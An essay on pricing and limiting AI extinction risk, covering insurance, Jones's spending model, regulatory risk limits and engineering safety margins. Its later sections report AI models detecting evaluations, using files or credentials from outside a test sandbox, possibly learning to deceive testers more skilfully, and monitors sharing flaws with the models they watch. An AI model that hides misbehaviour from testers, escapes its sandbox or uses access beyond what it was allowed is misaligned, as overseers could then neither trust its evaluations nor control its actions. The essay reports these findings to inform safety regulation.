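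If the same calculations applied to AI, risk aversion would be a reason to spend more on safety at the 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe that surveyed researchers gave. For people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, it could be a reason to spend less.

But Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result depends on the victim surviving and still having a use for money. If extinction makes wealth worthless, having spent money on failed safety research doesn't make extinction any worse. Prevention then only makes the worst outcome less likely, and a more risk-averse person should be willing to pay at least as much for it as a less risk-averse one. The result applies again when people survive the disaster, or when the precaution takes away something they would have enjoyed before it, as when a generation postpones useful technology for decades and dies anyway.

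### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of MIRI has proposed that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". He starts from liability insurance. A firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for is making other people bear part of its risk, and he thinks even libertarians should regard this as a kind of theft. But an ordinary policy against destroying the world would cost almost nothing, because the insurer would know it would never have to pay. So Soares wants the companies to pay in advance, directly to everyone whose life they put at risk, with more reckless companies paying more.

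One reader objected that a contract that pays out in advance isn't insurance. That seems right, because it doesn't pool risk or compensate anyone after a loss. It is closer to a tax on dangerous projects, or to buying people's permission. It could still prevent a catastrophe by making those projects unprofitable.

Another reader estimated the bill, using the 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 that the median forecaster gave in the 2022 tournament. If the world is worth 20 years of its output and the companies pay in 77 yearly instalments, they owe about $100 billion a year. A value of a statistical life of $10 million gives a far larger sum. Each person would be due $38,000, and eight billion people would be due about $300 trillion, or three years of world output. (That is too high for the whole world, since poorer people generally have less to spend on reducing their risk of death.)

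The two bills use the same probability and differ only in how they value the loss. A company would dispute both the probability and the valuation, and even if both were settled, some people might refuse any sum. The reader who estimated the bill also spotted a loophole. Instead of paying cash, a company could promise humanity a slightly larger share of the future wealth from superintelligence and carry on as before. Soares offers his scheme as an ideal and doesn't expect governments to adopt it. In practice, he advocates an international shutdown of AI development, enforced by states.

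### Insurers as safety inspectors

A more conventional proposal is for insurers to set safety standards for AI companies, as they once did for house builders. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where builders packed wooden houses tightly together and fires spread. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer there in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread knowledge of fire prevention and improved firefighters' equipment. Later insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they founded an institute that rated cars' crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags.

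Trout and colleagues have a commercial interest in this idea. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, and Trout is a consultant to it. They say the critical thing still missing is better models of the risks from the most advanced AI, which the company is trying to supply. Their historical examples don't depend on that interest. They also say regulation will struggle to keep pace with AI, and their claim that insurance would work better calls for more caution.

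Moral hazard is the standard objection, since insured companies may take more risks. A post from the Institute for Law & AI accepts this danger but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where people already had too little reason to be careful. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner isn't paid for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits because it has fewer fires to pay for.

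This incentive weakens as disasters get larger. An insurer with $1 billion available for claims loses $1 billion whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Extinction would never lead to a claim. Standards written to prevent ordinary accidents might also reduce the extreme danger, as better wiring helps prevent both small fires and large ones. For AI, this depends on whether extreme failures have the same causes as ordinary ones. Trout and colleagues mostly have in mind something on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which is a more plausible target for insurers than extinction.

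### Why insurers exclude AI

While some companies try to sell AI insurance, many established insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims. In July 2025 Kevin Kalinich, a senior executive at the insurance broker Aon, told a US Senate subcommittee that exclusions were already appearing, including in professional liability policies that don't cover decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). The same year, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. That November, three large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. Wilkins, covering the story in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, quoted the complaint that AI is "too much of a black box".

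The Insurance Services Office, which drafts forms that much of the industry uses, followed in January 2026 with three standard exclusions. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The exclusions are optional, though Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) tells policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption.

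The extent of the retreat is still unclear. According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. But in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article thinks some insurers will prefer to cover AI for an extra charge. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers sometimes cover AI explicitly but more often exclude it.

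Wilkins thinks people should learn something from this caution, because insurers are about as close to rational actors as large companies get. It is decent evidence that AI's ordinary liabilities are hard to price, but it isn't evidence about extinction. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities, as the lawyer told Insurance Journal. And an insurer that privately expected AI to kill everyone would have no financial reason to exclude that event from its coverage.

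Kalinich gives two explanations for the difficulty. Insurers have little data on past losses from problems such as deepfakes or faulty robots, though this may improve with time. AI losses could also happen together, whereas insurance traditionally relies on independent risks. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a similar warning from a reinsurance broker that if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one flaw in it could harm them all at once.

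Suppose the 10,000 houses in the fire example all burn in the same fire or not at all, with the same 0.3 percent chance each year. Each household's expected loss is still $900, but the insurer now faces a small chance of owing $3 billion instead of paying for about 30 houses every year. It needs investors who are ready to lose that sum. If they want 1 percent a year more than safe bonds pay, each household's share is $3,000. The households would pay at most $1,373, so they go uninsured, even though their risk is no greater than before.

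A national government could cover such a loss by taxing or borrowing from people whose houses didn't burn, but extinction would leave nobody to tax or borrow from. People who can't pool a loss may reasonably pay more than its expected size to prevent it. Cook and Graham repeat Zeckhauser's example of a community without fire insurance that pays $12,000 a year to rent a fire engine, which prevents an annual fire loss of $10,000. If its members could organise an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. They pay the extra $2,000 to remove the risk of being the one whose house burns, which makes sense only because the engine reliably puts the fire out.

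## How much it would be worth spending to reduce AI risk

The community in Zeckhauser's example can work out what its fire engine is worth because it knows how much fire damage the engine prevents. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to do the same for reducing AI risk. He assumes that people will build advanced AI and that it might kill everyone, and asks what share of their income they should spend to make that less likely.

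He starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $86,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, that comes to roughly 5 percent of income a year. The calculation counts only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations.

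But $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, which no one can currently do. Jones built a model to work out how much people should pay to reduce the risk partially.

### The model

A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, the danger is over for good. The person chooses *x* to maximise

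*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount factor, slightly below 1, for benefits that come later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment today as it adds to the expected value of surviving. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three things:

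*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V* / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

- *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *x*/*y*.
- η is how well spending works: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ is the size of the risk.
- The last term is the value of future life relative to consumption. Dividing by *u*′(*c*), the utility of one extra dollar, turns utility into dollars, and dividing by *c* turns dollars into years of consumption.

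Jones's slides give an example with deliberately low numbers. Suppose η is 0.01, meaning that spending 1 percent more would cut a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Since 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

### Jones's results

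To go further, Jones has to say how the risk responds to any amount of spending. He assumes that money can remove only part of it, and that each dollar removes a little less than the one before:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*ax*)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The constant *a* measures how effective spending is. Jones sets it by choosing ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The danger arrives after ten years.

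| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

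Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing random values for the risk (0 to 2 percent), the share of it that could be removed (none to all), the effectiveness of spending (a similarly wide range), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), and the time until the danger arrives (5 to 20 years). Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

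Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending for the price of one

The baseline level of spending would cost more than the risk reduction is worth if a life is valued at $10 million. An American who pays 15.8 percent of $86,000 each year for ten years pays about $136,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000.

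The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model multiplies the effect of spending by ten because people spend for ten years, but it counts only one year's cost. Counting the cost of all ten years changes the baseline answer from 15.8 percent to zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulations would presumably give zero as well. The hand calculation still supports some spending, but only 1.8 percent of one year's income in total, or 0.18 percent a year for ten years.

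Each ten-year result in the table is correct for a risk ten times as large as the one stated. The 15.8 percent is the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. These two risks are the medians from the AI Impacts surveys, so someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates and Jones's baseline effectiveness should still want to spend these amounts. At that effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should not want to spend anything. Jones says his argument works even at 1 percent, but once all the costs are included, it depends much more on how large the risk is.

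### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues from what Americans did during Covid-19. They gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a disease that killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so spending on a similar scale might be reasonable.

He doesn't want to rely on this too heavily. The pandemic was fairly short, whereas spending on AI risk might have to continue for a decade or more. Few people would argue that 4 percent was the ideal amount, and it may have been too little. In 2020, he and two other economists estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent.

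The comparison also leaves out what Americans got for their 4 percent, which was the deaths the precautions prevented. The 0.3 percent died despite the precautions. To judge whether the 4 percent was worth it, one would need to know how many deaths were prevented.

The economist Lashkari raises a related problem in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and could see who was dying, but it is less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. He suggests climate change as another comparison, though its trends are more predictable than AI's and its disasters more concrete. By his figures, about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of US spending goes to climate prevention and mitigation.

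### A planner who would give up seven-eighths of consumption

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* reports far larger numbers. Its planner would give up 87.5 percent of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance that AI causes immediate extinction. This is again the amount worth paying if the risk is certain to be removed, since the calculation has no equivalent of Jones's η.

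The figure is so large because the planner expects the future to be so good. If all goes well, consumption grows by 30 percent a year, so a society that gives up seven-eighths of its consumption is only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been.

The planner has logarithmic utility, like the household with the $300,000 house, and the share of consumption the planner would *keep* works out as

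*e*^(−*p* × (ln *C*₀ + *g*/*r*))

where *p* is the risk, *g* the growth rate, *r* the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and *C*₀ today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. With a 10 percent risk, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the published result implies that *C*₀ is about 47,000. That would mean life is worth living on little more than a dollar a year. If the threshold were instead a fiftieth of today's consumption, and growth stayed at its historical 1.75 percent, the planner would give up 36 percent. That is still an enormous sum, but well under half as much.

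Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. The planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30 percent growth. A somewhat more risk-averse planner, whom they consider more realistic, would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance. Jones found a similar pattern in a 2024 model of AI and growth. Nobody has a good way to choose between these planners, because economists estimate risk aversion from decisions about money and work rather than about extinction.

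### What donors spend now

The best current count of spending on AI safety is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists 13 philanthropic funders. Its forecasts of their giving in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of around $50 million for 2020.

The total is rough because many of the figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The larger uncertainty comes from what the total omits, mainly government budgets and the AI companies' own safety teams. Those teams may not be big. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thinks everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

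Donations of $1.85 billion are about 0.006 percent of US GDP. One percent would be more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times as much. Even if the uncounted spending were five times as large as the donations, the total would be below 0.04 percent. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, a year of donations would pay for less than three weeks of the company's computing and infrastructure.

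This doesn't prove that donors should give more, since the right amount depends on what the money would achieve.

### What a dollar of safety research buys

Nobody can say how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas a homeowner's insurance policy states what the insurer will pay after a fire. Lashkari's slides put two question marks over the 0.01 that Jones uses for η. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) similarly asked what another economic model assumed about risk reduction per dollar.

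Jones doesn't claim to know φ and ξ, so he varies them widely and reports how often large spending is still worthwhile. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but the simulations aren't evidence of what the values are. He draws both evenly from about 0 to 1, which assumes that on average half the risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate about half of the removable risk. Someone with no idea whether the research works might well choose a lower average.

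His pessimistic cases also change one value at a time. If only a fifth of the risk is removable and spending a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of that, his formula gives optimal spending of zero at a 1 percent risk. With ten years of costs included, it gives zero even at 10 percent.

The ranges also stop at zero, although spending could make things worse. The same commenter points out that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If some of them are right, part of the $1.85 billion is increasing the risk, and a larger budget might not help.

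We have better information about defence against asteroids. In 2022 NASA's DART mission hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path, which proved that the method can work. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, guesses that the US programme has halved the danger from such objects. By her estimate, the roughly $3 billion spent cut Americans' risk of dying this way over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about 4,000 statistical lives at $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones uses. So Americans pay much less than the model implies they should, even for a precaution that has been shown to work. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that each country may leave the others to pay.

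Even without a measurement for AI, one can calculate how much risk a budget would have to remove to be worth its cost. The table shows this for ten years of spending. The calculation assumes that Americans pay the whole bill, counts only American lives, at $10 million each, and ignores discounting.

| Spending each year | Cost per American over ten years | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) | As a share of a 1 percent risk | As a share of a 5 percent risk |
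|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion (donations expected in 2026) | $54 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| A third of 1 percent of GDP | $2,900 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 percent of GDP | $8,600 | 0.09 | 9% | 2% |
| 8.1 percent of GDP (Jones's average) | $70,000 | 0.7 | 70% | 14% |

Donations at the present level would be worthwhile if ten years of them reduced a 1 percent risk by about one part in 1,850. Jones's baseline curve implies less than half that reduction, but it probably underestimates what small budgets can achieve. On the curve, the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the hundredth billion, whereas researchers with little money can start with the most promising work. It would be surprising if a whole field of research couldn't do a little better than the curve, unless its mistakes cancel out its successes.

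Spending 8.1 percent of GDP is much harder to defend. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending would have to remove most of it to be worthwhile, and no one has evidence that research can do that at any price. Even if the risk is 5 percent, the spending would have to remove a seventh of it.

Jones's slides include the claim that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. This is true if the risk is 5 percent and the spending eliminates at least 1/175 of that risk. But $100 billion is more than 50 times what donors expect to give this year, and the field would have to find people and projects worth funding. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which would mean giving up some of AI's benefits as well as the money.

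## Safety margins in engineering

To decide how much to spend on safety, a government has to know what the spending would achieve. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors hand much of that problem to the builder. They set a limit on the chance of disaster, and the builder has to show that a design stays within it before anyone uses it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, wants a similar rule for AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told US senators that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, which is "how we regulate nuclear power, aviation, and medicines". His argument is roughly:

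1. Nobody may carry passengers in a new airliner or start a new reactor until its builder has shown that a disaster is very unlikely.
2. Advanced AI could do far more harm than an airliner or a reactor.
3. So its developers should have to show that a disaster is even less likely.

Here the developer has to supply the risk estimate, and not knowing the risk is a reason against release. A critic therefore can't resist the conclusion by calling the number a guess, as they can with the 10 percent in the plane story. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this burden of proof as normal in high-risk industries. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite default, that whoever wants a restriction has to justify it.

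Which default is right depends on the second premise. Spreadsheet publishers don't have to prove that their software is safe. Planes and reactors face stricter rules because everyone agrees that they can kill people. So Russell's argument needs some evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, though it doesn't need a precise probability.

### The limits that regulators set

American and European regulators require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The number came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than that, or 1 serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner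 could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a target of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe reactor core damage per year of operation. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended 1 in 100,000 for new plants. The Commission also has a goal that a plant should raise the risk of dying of cancer for people living nearby by no more than 0.1 percent of what it would otherwise be. *Taking control* (2023), which argues for a comparable limit for AI, misreports this goal as a chance below 0.1 percent that the reactor increases cancer risks at all.

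Some limits are much looser. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to MIRI's reliability engineer, and everyone on board knows the danger.

Russell proposes a limit on the risk of extinction from AI in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He supposes that an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, and infers that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

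| Event | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Severe core damage, US target | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Severe core damage, international advice for new plants | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Death of the crew on a NASA mission | 1 in 270 per mission |
| Human extinction from AI, Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |

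Russell's limit on extinction risk is easier to defend than the way he reached it. He started from a figure for a meltdown that is a thousand times stricter than the American target. If he had started from the real target and made the same adjustment for extinction, his limit would have been 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. With eight billion people alive, that allows 8,000 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. His own limit allows 8 to 80, fewer than air crashes cause in most years.

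He concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times higher. Both risks exceed even the looser limit, which is derived from the real reactor target.

The Manhattan Project faced a similar question, because some of its scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. MIRI recounts that Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. That threshold is 300 times the looser end of Russell's range, though it applied to a single event rather than a yearly risk. Unlike AI researchers, physicists also understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the chance.

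### Showing what nobody can test

An airliner's builder can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying the plane. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If an airliner has three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

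This is true only if the failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

*AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, in Japan Today, reports that David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework before leaving the company, wants AI laboratories to adopt layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. He reasons that people will inevitably make mistakes, so no single mistake should be enough to cause a disaster. But this works only if the layers don't all fail for the same reason. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a flaw that makes the monitored copy misbehave may also make the monitor overlook the misbehavior.

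### How a margin works

Engineers give structures a safety margin, the amount by which a design's strength exceeds its expected load. Suppose bridges of one design carry an average load of 100 tonnes and have an average strength of 150 tonnes. The margin is 50 tonnes, but a bridge could still fail because traffic is heavier on some days and some bridges are weaker than others.

Suppose load and strength vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 tonnes. The difference between them averages 50 tonnes, with a standard deviation of

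√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

The bridge fails when its strength minus the load drops below zero. Zero is 3.5 standard deviations below the average difference, so the bridge fails in about one in 4,900 cases. If load and strength each have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, zero is less than 1.8 standard deviations below the average, and the bridge fails in about one in 26 cases.

| Standard deviation of load and of strength | Chance of failure at an average strength of 150 | Average strength needed for a 1 in a billion chance |
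|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,900 | 185 |
| 20 | 1 in 26 | 270 |

The same margin can therefore be good or nearly useless, and nobody can tell which without knowing how much load and strength vary. An engineer who thinks the two standard deviations are equally likely should put the chance of failure at about 1 in 52, which is much closer to the bad case than to the good one. The figures in the last column are also correct only if the bell curve holds far beyond anything engineers have observed, but floods and storms produce extreme loads more often than a bell curve predicts.

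### The shuttle's factor of three

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but on some flights it did. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, managers considered an earlier flight on which the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would seal until it was cut a full radius deep, so they said there was a safety factor of three.

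The physicist Richard Feynman attacked this reasoning in his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor. Its designers never meant the beam to crack, so they no longer understand what is happening to it. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but even the data behind it included cases with twice the predicted damage. *Challenger* then launched in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, which made the rubber slower to seal. The managers were therefore uncertain of the load on the seals, had strength measurements from different conditions, and had no good estimate of how much either the load or the strength could vary.

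Price notes that NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA lost *Challenger* on the programme's 25th flight, and had lost two shuttles in 135 flights when the programme ended in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

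The engineers' estimate was partly a personal judgement, and it was much more accurate than the official figure. This gives some support for relying on the judgement of AI researchers, although rocket engineers had many earlier failures to draw on.

### Whose job it is to listen

Price is more interested in how people handled the warning. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

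Price argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is worse than a false alarm. A criminal court tries hardest to avoid the opposite mistake, convicting an innocent person.

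Sometimes a particular person or body has the duty to apply this rule. A ship's captain decides whether to slow down for icebergs, and NASA had committees to assess its engineers' advice. They failed, but it was clear who was responsible. In 2023, Price thought AI had no such institutions yet, so the duty fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals. He criticised *Nature* for an editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thought the journal lacked the expertise to dismiss the danger, and he objected that it had questioned the motives of the people giving the warning.

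In most of Price's examples, a false alarm does little harm, so the examples give little guidance on how much to sacrifice for safety. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, and a patient with indigestion loses an afternoon to tests. Halting AI for years because of a false alarm would be a far greater sacrifice.

Some institutions, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, now examine AI models. But Japan Today reports that AI executives left a White House meeting in autumn 2026 with a commitment to regulate themselves, using internal controls and outside analysts. Under that arrangement, the people who want to launch a model would still decide whether it is safe.

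### Load, strength and destructive tests for AI

For AI, the load would be whatever pushes a system towards catastrophe, including malicious users, unfamiliar situations and the system's own ability and tendency to get around controls. The strength would be how much of this its training, monitoring and containment can withstand. Neither has a unit of measurement. The strength of these safeguards is unknown, and the load on them tends to grow as developers make systems more capable.

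Another difference is that people can search an AI system for weaknesses, whereas traffic crosses a bridge without anyone trying to find its weakest beam. Stuart Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Under the usual rating formula, a program that far ahead should lose about 1 game in 300. Yet *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to the Senate, reports that an average player could beat the programs with an odd but legal style of play that wouldn't trouble a human opponent. The programs had a real margin against ordinary play, but it disappeared once someone searched for a weakness.

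Engineers often measure a design's strength by breaking a test copy. An airliner's wing must carry 1.5 times the greatest load its builder expects in service. In 2006, Airbus bent an A380 test wing until it snapped at about 1.45 times that load, slightly below the requirement, and then strengthened the design.

The closest AI equivalent of a load test is to give a model an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave in a simulated environment. But testers can't apply the full load, because that would mean giving the system a real chance to take control. A wing breaks at the same load whether or not it is being tested, but Robinson adds that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in actual use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude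 Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

Training a model on the tests creates a further problem. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If developers train a model until it stops deceiving the testers, they may have taught it honesty, or they may have turned an evident failure into a hidden one by teaching it to deceive more skilfully.

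In December 2025 the same engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after all its precautions. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Its evidence included a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment). Help Net Security reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. The figure for the earlier Mythos 5 was 39 percent.

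That is a large improvement, but 3.1 percent can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe, because the tested behaviour is far less serious than a catastrophe and the testers made it easier than it should be in normal use. Treating the remaining 97 percent as a margin comes close to repeating the managers' mistake about the O-rings, since the model wasn't supposed to leave the sandbox at all. A rating of "low" also doesn't answer "How safe is safe enough?", a question that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues AI safety frameworks fail to answer.

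*Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that developers borrow another method from established industries, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The simplest argument is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. As systems improve, that becomes harder to argue, and developers have to show instead that their controls would hold or that the system is trustworthy, which raises again the problems of measuring strength.

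### Breeding birds to carry passengers

AI companies object that they can't comply with any numerical limit on risk. Russell answers with a parable in *AI* (2024), a talk to other safety researchers. In the parable, the aviation industry has given up on machines and bred enormous birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders reply that nobody can guarantee what a bird will do. Russell argues that the breeders chose to work with birds, just as AI companies chose to train systems they don't understand.

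He concedes that regulators would struggle to define "safe" for AI. Safety is easy to define for a plane, he told Handelsblatt (2026), because a plane should stay off the ground except when someone wants it to land, whereas a general-purpose AI system can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes starting with "red lines", behaviours that are plainly unacceptable, such as a system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove before release that a system won't cross them. He accepts that a system could meet this requirement and still be dangerous.

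Current methods may not be able to meet even this limit. If they can't, the argument from engineering has a much stronger conclusion than it first appears to, because a developer that can't meet a limit can't release the system. MIRI's engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in safety research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from the surveyed researchers' median of 5 percent, the best case would leave a risk of 1 in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

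### How jet engines became safe

Yann LeCun thinks it is too early to ask for such proofs. In remarks quoted by TechSpot, he argued that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compares the feared scenario, in which a superintelligence escapes as soon as someone turns it on, to building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand people without testing it. He thinks real engineers would not do something so stupid. Engineers spent decades refining airliners, and he expects AI developers to do the same with their systems.

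The history of the one-in-a-billion target supports him. Regulators derived it from the industry's existing accident record. The Wright brothers could never have met it, so there might have been no aviation if governments had required that level of proof from the start.

But thousands of passengers died in crashes during this process of trial and error, as TIME's editor pointed out in a note added to the interview. After each crash, there were still people to investigate it and change the next plane. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people too, but says they "will not wipe out humanity". His argument depends on this assumption, which the people he is answering dispute. Russell compares a world with AI more powerful than humans to a plane that takes off without any earlier test flight, never lands, and has to work perfectly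 forever.

LeCun's partial answer is that he expects progress to be gradual and thinks designers can build in objectives that a system has to obey. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures may be small, and developers may learn from them what to fix in the next. This works if weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons, but not if a failure appears only once a system is capable enough to cause it. For example, how a model behaves when it can't escape human control is little evidence of how it would behave if it could.

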